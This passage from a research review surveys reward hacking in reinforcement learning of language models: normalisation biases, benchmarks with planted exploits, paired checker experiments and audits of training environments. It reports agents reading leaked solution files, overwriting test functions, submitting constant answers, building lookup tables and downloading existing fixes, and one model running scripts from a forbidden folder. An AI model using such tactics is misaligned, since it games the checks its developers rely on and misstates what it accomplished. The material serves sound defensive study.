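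A group contributes to the gradient only if it contains at least one success. If a task's true success rate is 1 percent, a group of 16 that contributes must therefore have an observed success rate of at least 6.25 percent. This makes a single success in the group look less unusual than it is, giving it an advantage of 3.87 instead of the 9.95 it would have if the true rate were known. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias but doesn't remove it.

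Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on real data using 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated the share of the total gradient that would come from problems with a success rate below 10 percent or above 90 percent. In the large-group limit, the division raises this share from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised the share from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, so the built-in weighting has a real but modest effect at common group sizes.

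In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of tasks reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each simulated task had its own independent success rate, so learning one task could not help with another. The division also at least doubles every update, so part of the gap may reflect faster training in general.

### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this weighting a "question-level difficulty bias". They argued that questions that are too easy or too hard should not gain weight merely because their scores vary little. They also objected to GRPO's division by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one.

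Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. Its advantage is the score minus the group mean, which equals the RLOO advantage up to a constant factor. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter, as removing the length division should. Because they removed both divisions together, their comparison gives little evidence about the difficulty bias.

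*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division by the standard deviation separately. Removing it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned model supplied detailed but noisy scores, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Removing it helps with noisy scores because when all the answers to a question are about equally good, most of the differences between their scores are noise, which the division enlarges. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the lower bound on the error in a task's gradient rises as the variance of its rewards falls.

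Such comparisons need care because dropping the division also makes updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the update from a lone success shrinks by nearly a factor of 3 in a group of eight, and by up to a factor of 10 in groups of 64 to 128. If an exploit spreads more slowly without the division, the cause may simply be slower learning.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) has more direct evidence on exploitation. The researchers trained models on the number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, whose test a model can tamper with, and audited some of the rollouts with a stronger checker. One method scales up each correction to account for the unaudited rollouts, so that the rewards are right on average. This held exploitation to 0.82 percent. When the researchers added division by the group's standard deviation, exploitation levelled off at 19.06 percent.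 A large correction also raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the correction and the rewards are no longer right on average.

The division does not always have this effect. Another audit method in the same paper suppressed exploitation with or without it. Over three runs without the division, late exploitation was at most 0.12 percent, and the share of correct solutions was 4 to 11 percentage points higher than with it. The stronger checker accounted for most of the suppression, and the normalisation determined how much of the checker's information reached the policy.

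#### Choosing or regrouping tasks

Other methods change which tasks contribute to the gradient. DAPO, a 2025 training method, discards groups of attempts that all received the same score and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it improved the hardest tasks fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Bailey and colleagues trained their solver only on theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts. Their method solved more targets than two others, including a group-based one whose outputs became too uniform. The methods also differed in other ways, so the difficulty limit may not explain the result.

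*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) keeps the division but regroups samples by the image's visual complexity and the model's confidence, so that it normalises scores among samples of similar difficulty.

### When an exploit is the only success

Difficulty affects exploitation because it determines how many honest rollouts succeed in the same group as an exploit. If k of 16 rollouts succeed, counting the exploit, GRPO gives each successful rollout an advantage of √((16 − k)/k).

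| Honest successes besides the exploit | GRPO advantage | Score minus mean (Dr. GRPO) | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the exploit's advantage is about eight times larger when it is the only success than when 12 honest rollouts also succeed. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, it is five times larger. Dr. GRPO would therefore weaken the effect of difficulty but leave most of it, because the effect comes mainly from comparing each rollout with its group.

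On the easier task, the 12 honest solutions and the one exploit have the same advantage, so training makes them all more likely and favours neither kind. On the hard task, training reinforces only the exploit.

A difficulty bonus can make this worse. If the reward for a hard task is multiplied by five, the lone exploit's RLOO advantage rises from 1 to 5. The bonus is meant to encourage honest work on hard problems, but here only the exploit receives it. Under GRPO the advantage remains 3.87 because normalization cancels the bonus, which prevents it from encouraging honest work but also from strengthening the exploit.

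Filters that select informative groups have a similar weakness. If the model can't solve a task honestly but occasionally exploits its checker, a DAPO-style filter discards every group without a success, so the only groups it keeps contain exploits.

The difficulty reward for proposers also favours tasks that the solver passes rarely and only by an exploit. If the solver passes such a task once in 16 attempts, the proposer earns 15/16, or about 0.94, which is nearly the maximum. Bailey and colleagues largely avoided this risk by using Lean to check the proofs.

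These are calculations, but they agree with Lyu and colleagues' paired runs and with the keyword runs, in which exploits spread more easily when the model could not succeed honestly.

### Planted exploits in easy and hard tasks

Tests of finished models also link harder tasks to more frequent exploits, but they involve no training, so they can't show how hard tasks change a policy. If models also exploited hard tasks more often at the start of a training run, those tasks would produce more exploits to reinforce and fewer honest successes to compete with them.

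Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in a collection of text-based games and called the result Hack-Verifiable TextArena. Software records each use of an exploit, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent cheated. In single-player games, the agent can find a bug in the game's code or a file containing the solution. In Wordle, for example, the game completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

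They varied the difficulty of three games and gave five models ten attempts at each level.

| Game | What changes | Five levels, easiest first |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5, 15, 25, 35, 50 |

For most models and games, the exploitation rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten attempts, but the pattern recurs across quite different games. In the Tower of Hanoi, the rise could be because harder games last longer and give the agent more time to look around. This explanation fits Wordle less well, because harder games allow fewer guesses and looking through files doesn't use any up.

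In Wordle, Roth and colleagues hid the solution in a file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level they told the agent where the file was, and at the hardest they encrypted it and placed it among many decoys. The exploitation rate fell as the file got harder to find. Two of the models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time when told where it was and never at any other level.

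All five models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and less still when explicitly told not to hack, but some cheating continued. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated somewhat less when told this.

The software counts opening a solution file as an exploit, even if the agent was only exploring or never used what it read. The prompt also mentioned the file system without saying which files were off limits. The rates therefore include some behaviour that did not raise the score and some that a user might not consider cheating.

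#### Newer models on practical tasks

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) applied the method to 89 coding and system-administration tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They added an "admin" folder with the reference solution and the tests, along with a note explaining what the files were for. They tested five models under five prompts, in 2,225 runs.

| Instruction added to the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
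|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Don't exploit any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the admin folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

In the runs with the general warning about vulnerabilities, the models again cheated more on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues defined difficulty by how long the models took to solve a task legitimately, and counted tasks that no model solved as hard. The result is weaker evidence than the games provide, because the easy and hard tasks were different tasks, which may also differ in how useful the leaked files were. In the games, only the difficulty setting changed.

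Specific instructions worked much better than general ones, but a developer can write them only for known exploits. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition. That warning cut the rate by roughly half for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase could be due to chance because there were fewer than 90 runs per prompt.

All the rates are lower bounds because the software detects only the planted exploits. Even a precise ban left room for interpretation. In one run under the last instruction, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts in the forbidden folder and then reasoned that the ban covered reading them but not running them.

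## Experiments that change only the checker

The strongest evidence that a scoring rule causes exploitation comes from paired training runs that share a starting model, tasks and settings and differ only in the scoring rule or the loophole. If exploitation appears in only one run, that difference is the likely cause. The exploitation rate of a finished model is weaker evidence because it also reflects the model's training data and instructions. Evidence is also weaker when a company repairs a checker partway through a large training run, because the model has already changed and other parts of the training may change at the same time. *Countdown-Code* kept the flawed checker fixed and changed the warm-up data, while most of the experiments below change the checker and keep the data fixed.

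A useful pair of runs also needs a stricter measure of the intended task. This measure should score the outputs of both runs without influencing either. Otherwise, a higher score under the looser checker could come from more learning or more exploitation.

### A rule or a list of trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built such a pair around a logic puzzle. A model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a minimal logical rule that picks out the eastbound ones. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The table shows two possible outputs.

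| Output | Logic program | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | Accepts | Accepts |
| List | `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).` | Accepts | Rejects |

The rule means that a train T goes east if it has a car C that is red. The list only copies the labels from the puzzle. The first checker tests whether an output labels each given train correctly, so it accepts both.

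The second checker renames the trains and cars before testing the output, so train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but it keeps their colours and other attributes. The rule still works because t1 still has a red car, but the list fails because it contains nothing about t1. Helff and colleagues call this *isomorphic perturbation testing* because the renamed puzzle has the same logical structure as the original. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the first checker and fails the second. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models.

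#### The paired training runs

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps each. One copy received its reward from the first checker and the other from the second. Both checkers scored the outputs of both runs, with a maximum of 10 points.

In the run that used the first checker's score as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the first checker's score kept climbing while the second checker's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run that used the second checker's score, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

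This is direct evidence that a single weakness in a checker can cause exploitation. An experiment that stopped after 200 steps would have found almost no difference between the checkers. The second checker closed the loophole without making an honest rule harder to write, unlike the ban on the letter "v" that sped up the spread of "silver".

The near-zero gap does not prove that the second model always found the intended rule. An output could memorise each train by its mix of colours and shapes, without using names. Renaming would not affect such an output, so it would pass both checkers.

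#### Shortcuts in finished models

Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table gives the number of shortcuts at each level, and the last column shows how many of the hardest puzzles each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
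| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Shortcuts were far more common on harder puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, but GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more shortcuts and more real solutions.

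Some shortcuts were disguised. In one case, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but the rule was that a train goes east if it has any of the specific cars on a list.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in eight other models, which they classify as not trained with verifiable rewards. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. This evidence is much weaker than that from the paired runs, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Of the three open models documented as trained with verifiable rewards, two also produced no shortcuts. The third, OLMo 3.1, was trained with reinforcement learning for longer than OLMo 3 and produced 13 shortcuts.

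All of these results come from one kind of puzzle, and the training experiment used only one model size. Whether the same thing happens in other tasks, such as mathematical reasoning, is still an open question.

### Tests that a model can replace

A second pair of conditions keeps the tests the same and varies whether the model can replace them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares ways to prevent exploitation in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Its coding environment scores answers to LeetCode problems by calling a function, run_tests(), that contains the tests. When the loophole is open, the model can replace this function by defining its own run_tests(), and even an empty one passes. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

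Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole, or tried to, in only 0.09 percent of its answers. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four steps, roughly as often as "Tuesday" appeared in the forest stories. Exploitation still took over within about 80 to 100 steps in every run with the loophole.

| Model | Answers that pass only the model's own tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | About 0% |
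| Trained for 200 steps without the loophole | About 0% |
| Trained for 200 steps with the loophole | About 79% |

Another 14 percent of the last model's answers were correct but also replaced the test function. At most 21 percent of its answers were correct, so at least two thirds of its correct answers included an unnecessary exploit. Solving the problem no longer added to the score, and towards the end of some runs, answers that relied on the exploit alone increasingly replaced correct ones.

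The model had also learned something more general than the name run_tests(), since it still replaced the function when each evaluation problem used a name drawn at random from ten similar ones.

The original prompt may have contributed to the problem. In one variation, the prompt explained that the function checks the answer and raises an error if a test fails, and the trained model exploited the loophole only about 21 percent of the time. This was a single run, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

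#### Penalising the exploit

The same environment made it possible to test penalties, because the complete set of real tests can identify every exploit. When exploits lost their reward for correctness, exploitation stayed at about zero. Surprisingly, these runs also solved more problems than the runs without a loophole, and nobody has explained why. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* concludes that its best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole.

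A detector that was right 90 percent of the time was less reliable, and exploitation broke out in one of three runs. The scoring rule explains how this can happen. A passing answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and a detected exploit kept only the 0.5. If the detector catches nine exploits in ten, an exploit earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest failure earns 0.5, so a model that can't solve a problem still does better by exploiting the test. Increasing the penalty from 3 to 4 points would lower the exploit's average to −0.1. But a detector sometimes flags honest answers by mistake, and a larger penalty would punish those answers more heavily.

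### Which checker errors do harm

A flawed checker does not always teach a model to exploit it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of what happens when a checker accepts wrong answers. The first is that such errors have fairly little effect on training. For example, models trained with noisy checkers finished within one point of models trained with clean ones. In a preregistered comparison of weak and strengthened test suites for code, the wrong programs that the trained model wrote also seem to have been ones that the original model already wrote. The second account is that training amplifies the errors, as it did in *Countdown-Code* and in the train puzzles.

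These findings need not conflict, because checkers can be wrong in different ways. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of checker error on a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. The model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered. Each request has ten features, such as the requester's role and past violations. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can go through all of them and work out which features determined each decision.

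The exact score is essentially the F1 of the features the model names. One of the flawed checkers instead tests whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, which researchers call *sufficiency*. Suppose three features determine a decision and no others matter.

| Explanation | Sufficiency | Precision | Recall | Exact score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the three features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
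| Names those three and five others | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the checker does not penalize extra ones. Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each checker, while the exact checker scored every rollout without affecting the training. The exact score on new policies was 0.731 at the start of training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

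| Checker used for training | Its own score at the end | Exact score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |
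| Language model reads the explanation | 1.00 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall checkers produced the clearest exploitation. Their scores became almost perfect while the explanations got worse. The model padded its answers with extra features, and these were the only runs where the average number of features named rose above the range seen across all runs at the start of training. The decision-only checker instead gave no gradient on 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every rollout stated the right decision and the scores within each group were equal.

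The outdated checker gave low scores to good explanations but did no measurable harm. Group-based training depends on how a checker ranks the rollouts in a group, and this checker mostly ranked them correctly. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured the *selection error*, the probability that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. This error was 0.50 for the decision-only checker, 0.21 for sufficiency, and about 0.02 to 0.04 for the two outdated policies they list.

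They also conclude that generous checkers are more dangerous than harsh ones. For the same selection error, and after allowing for steps without a gradient, checkers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that scored too low. The total damage was about the same, however. Compared with training on the exact score, training with the sufficiency checker lost 0.22 points and training with 15 percent noise lost 0.21. A developer would have noticed a problem from the noisy checker's low scores, but the sufficiency checker's scores looked excellent.

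Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. Sufficiency did damage in all ten new comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.10 points, and in three of them the damage was within two standard errors of zero. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of parameters trained, but none accounted for it, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

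### Closing shortcuts for finished agents

Changing only the environment also works without training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 released models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one task, an agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a leftover grading file that listed them and copied the answer. Thaman recorded the run as both a success and an exploit.

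Thaman then tried four changes to the environment, first one at a time and then together.

| Change | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or embedded codes at random | 5.2% |
| Check that each step really follows from the one before | 4.4% |
| Remove files that could reveal the answer | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and make it strict about formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

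If each change had removed its share of exploits independently, the four together would have left a rate of about 1.3 percent. The observed rate is lower, so the changes seem to have blocked largely different exploits.

The share of successful runs barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. An exploiting run could count as a success, so blocking the shortcuts would probably have lowered the rate by several points if the agents had needed them. Most of the agents that had cheated could apparently do the work without shortcuts.

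No model learned anything during this test, so it shows only that removing opportunities to cheat reduces cheating by models that already tend to do it. Part of the reduction is mechanical, since an agent can't copy a file that isn't there.

The agents also used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, even though the available exploits were the same. Honest solutions to the harder versions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploitation rate rose for all 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which went from 0 to 1.2 percent. Chance could explain the increases for individual models with very low rates, but not the overall pattern. Thaman expects such fixes to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

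### Learning a correction from preferences

In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew which flaw to repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed a method in October 2025 that can find and correct errors without anyone describing them in advance. They call it *preference-based reward repair*, and it needs three inputs:

- a proxy reward function written by the designer
- a reference policy to compare with, which doesn't have to be very good
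- a person's judgments about which of two attempts at the task is better

Each round trains a policy on the current reward and then pairs its attempts with attempts by the reference policy. The person picks the better attempt in each pair. A neural network then learns a correction, g, for each possible move, and the next round uses

repaired reward = original proxy + g.

The method fits g by modeling the probability of preferring attempt 1 to attempt 2 as 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are their total repaired rewards. Suppose a boat earns 12 points for circling in a lagoon and 10 for finishing the race, and the person prefers the finished race. Under the original proxy, this preference has a probability of only 0.12. Taking 4 points from circling would raise the probability to 0.88, but so would adding 4 points to finishing.

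The preference alone can't determine which correction is right, so the training objective has three parts. The first rewards agreement with the person's choices. The second discourages any correction when the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly. When the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, the third discourages changing the reward for the attempt the person preferred. In the boat example, the method would tend to lower the reward for circling. This suits the common case in which a proxy is too generous to bad behaviour. The second and third parts fade over the rounds, so the method can also correct a proxy that is too harsh.

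#### What the method guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first concerns *regret*, the total shortfall of the policies tried so far relative to the best one. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that preferences follow the formula above. It also requires an extra exploration step, which is impractical in complex tasks. The researchers left this step out of their experiments, so the regret guarantee doesn't cover them.

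The second guarantee, for the method without that step, is that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This is roughly because, if the reference policy were better, the person's choices would have shown it, and the repaired reward would then have led to a different policy.

This proof requires that the preferences contain no mistakes, that the comparisons cover all the relevant attempts, and that the policy is optimal for the repaired reward. It also assumes that people judge an attempt by how much worse its actions were than the best available ones. The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward, so they did not fully meet these conditions. A policy that is no worse than the reference policy can also still be poor if the reference policy is poor.

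#### Results in four simulations

The method was tested in four simulated tasks, none of which involves a language model.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the policy trained on the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
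| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't join |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered if the agent stands at a sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

After the first two corrections, the method did better than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the traffic task, it matched a method that learns a reward entirely from preferences. By the end, no alternative had beaten it in any task, and its policies were better than the reference policies in every task. Replacing the three-part objective with the standard one made the results less stable and generally worse.

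Each method had only three runs. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people. Extra training on the repaired rewards did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made the insulin policy worse, which suggests that the repaired insulin reward still contained errors.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) develops a related idea for the programmatic checkers used with language models. Its method audits some of the responses to check whether they are really correct, then uses the results to correct the training update. The paper derives conditions under which this correction both reduces exploitation and improves correctness. The correction did both in contextual bandits, simple problems in which an agent makes one decision and immediately receives its reward.

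## What revisions of training environments have shown

Developers who find a flaw in an environment already in use usually fix it and continue training, so there is no run without the fix for comparison. These revisions still provide evidence about which flaws occur in practice and how models respond to fixes.

### A bonus for falling over

Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, is an open-source library of reinforcement-learning environments. Some of its most widely used environments are simulated robots that run in the physics engine MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, estimates that hundreds or even thousands of papers have used them. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 5 of these environments came out in October 2024 and corrected two errors in the reward.

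The first involved a fixed "healthy" bonus, meant for each step that a robot stays upright. Earlier versions gave this bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, a fallen robot could not keep collecting points, because by default the episode ends on the first unhealthy step. *Mujoco* (2020), a blog post, reproduces the older code for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The code gave the bonus if the robot was healthy or if the setting that ends the episode after a fall was switched on. The error therefore added exactly one extra bonus per fall, and none if the robot completed the full 1,000 steps without falling.

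That bonus is 1 point in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, 5 in its *Humanoid* and 10 in its *Inverted Double Pendulum*. One point hardly matters for a well-trained Hopper, since the environment's documentation lists a reward threshold of 3,800.

The error also hardly changes the incentives. If Hopper falls on step 20, the old code gives it 20 points in bonuses and the new code gives it 19. If it falls on step 30, the totals are 30 and 29. The error adds one point to every episode that ends in a fall, so staying up for ten more steps gains 10 points under either version. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra step before a fall is worth 1 percent less under the old code.

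The foundation nevertheless says that the correction makes learning faster. Its announcement gives no figure for this and refers readers to a GitHub issue. It reports a separate 5 to 7 percent increase in training speed, which came from removing constant values from some robots' observations.

A small correction could speed up learning by making the reward reflect a fall sooner. Under the old code, the agent received the same bonus on the step when the robot fell as on any other step, so it could learn that falling was bad only from the rewards it missed afterwards. The new code lowers the reward on the step when the robot falls. As with potential-based shaping, a change that barely affects which policy is best can still affect how quickly an agent finds it.

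#### A cost that was always zero

The second error was in a penalty for large contact forces, such as those from a hard landing. The penalty was always zero in version 4 of Humanoid, and version 5 computes it.

In the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users reported that contact forces were zero in Ant, a four-legged robot, and in Humanoid when they ran on MuJoCo 2.0. Two researchers using the same version of an environment could therefore train on different rewards if they had installed different versions of MuJoCo.

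Version 4 then left contact forces out of Ant by default because a comparison had suggested that they made performance worse. Lightrun's copy of the bug report *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* points out that, in this comparison, only the runs with contact forces had a contact cost subtracted from their reward, so they could score lower even if the robot moved in exactly the same way. A maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong.

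The same problem affects direct comparisons of scores from versions 4 and 5. A Humanoid that walks identically in both can get a lower score in version 5 because of the contact cost. The size of the difference is hard to predict because the documentation is inconsistent about how the cost is limited. According to one passage, the limit on the cost is 10 points per step, twice the healthy bonus. In the formula, the limit applies before the cost is multiplied by a tiny weight, which would make the cost negligible.

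Version 5 also makes the friction equal under both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, which used to have much less under its right foot than its left. The block that the Pusher robot has to push is no longer lighter than air. Humanoid has fewer observations by default, so a network trained on version 4 does not fit version 5 without changes.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library's convention that any change in an environment's behaviour requires a new version number. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 of its MuJoCo environments but keeps version 4 available for reproducing older results (*MuJoCo*). Anyone can therefore train the same algorithm on both versions, or restore old reward terms one at a time to see the effect of each.

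### 305 repairs during one training run

In November 2026, the company General Reasoning described a much larger set of revisions in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). The company trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of up to nine copies that share a single reward. It used 147 environments and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

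The researchers had audited the environments before training, but they found many of the flaws only when the model exploited them. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt what the agents had submitted and checked what it did.

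| Flaw | Example | Repositories repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | An error message contains the answer | 60 |
| Misgrading or broken task | The stored answer is wrong | 34 |
| Constant-answer floor | "Always fail" earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch runs an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solution | The answer is still in the repository's history | 14 |
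| Reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup table | A program stores the outputs for known inputs | 2 |

One repository can appear in several rows, and the audit also covered problems such as crashes and server limits. Leaked answers were by far the most common flaw that models could exploit. No change to the scoring formula would have fixed the leaks, because models were rewarded for correct answers that they could find in the environment.

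#### Constant answers

In one task, agents had to write a graphics driver, which has to compile small programs called shaders, among other things. In 93 percent of the visible shader tests, the correct result was a failure to compile, so a driver that rejected every shader did very well. This trick accounted for about 80 percent of each of the three highest scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The trick alone therefore contributed about 0.57 to 0.61, more than the best legitimate driver's total score of 0.37.

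In another task, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. Printing "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, which was 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly 28.74 points.

A scoring formula can deny credit for constant answers and still reward guessing. One cryptography environment multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones. Always giving the same verdict scored zero, but guessing at random got about half of each kind right and so scored about a quarter of the marks. In a simulation, a random guesser scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial reference implementation.

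Zarov and colleagues replaced many such scores with ones that correct for chance, including Youden's *J*. If a is the share of valid cases a program accepts and b is the share of invalid cases it rejects, then

J = a + b − 1.

The table compares the formulas on a made-up test set in which 93 percent of cases are invalid. The honest program accepts 80 percent of the valid cases and rejects 90 percent of the invalid ones.

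| Program | Share correct | a × b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

When programs are scored by the share of answers they get right, the program that always rejects scores higher than the honest one. Only J gives a score of zero to both programs that ignore their input.

This correction works for yes-or-no verdicts, but other tasks have their own trivial answers. In a chemistry task, agents had to name the ingredients for making a given product, and the grader measured how similar their answer was to the true ingredients. Submitting the product itself scored 0.67, because a product closely resembles its ingredients. Honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Zarov and colleagues recommend testing every environment with constant, empty and do-nothing submissions, and making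 sure they all score about zero.

#### A lookup table that survived renaming

One task was to write a C compiler. The agents could see the test programs and had access to gcc, an existing compiler, because the task required it for the final steps of building a program. One agent ran gcc on all the test programs and stored the outputs in a table. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate compiler.

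The environment already checked for such tables by grading on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations changed only names and spacing. Helff and colleagues had closed a similar loophole in their train puzzles by renaming the trains. In this environment, the agent's table ignored names, comments and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs.

The developers then made deeper alterations, such as writing constants differently and adding redundant parentheses, and the table's failure rate rose from 0 to 98.6 percent. This is one of the few direct before-and-after comparisons in the audit, and only the test programs changed between the two measurements. The result applies only to that table. A later agent could build one that also ignores the new alterations, so Zarov and colleagues consider freshly generated programs the only complete fix.

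#### From the repository to the network

In many coding environments, the agent's task is to fix a real bug from a public repository. The developers' fix often remains in the repository's history, where the agent can look it up. Zarov and colleagues found this in SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two open collections of these tasks. In a third collection, 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished code on another branch. The researchers rebuilt the repositories so that agents could not reach anything later than the start of the task.

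In one audit after the repair, agents in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions downloaded the repository or the existing fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, and the other 42 averaged 0.05. The downloading sessions earned about 87 percent of the sample's total reward, so the model was still learning mainly to find existing solutions. The two groups may have faced tasks of different difficulty, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

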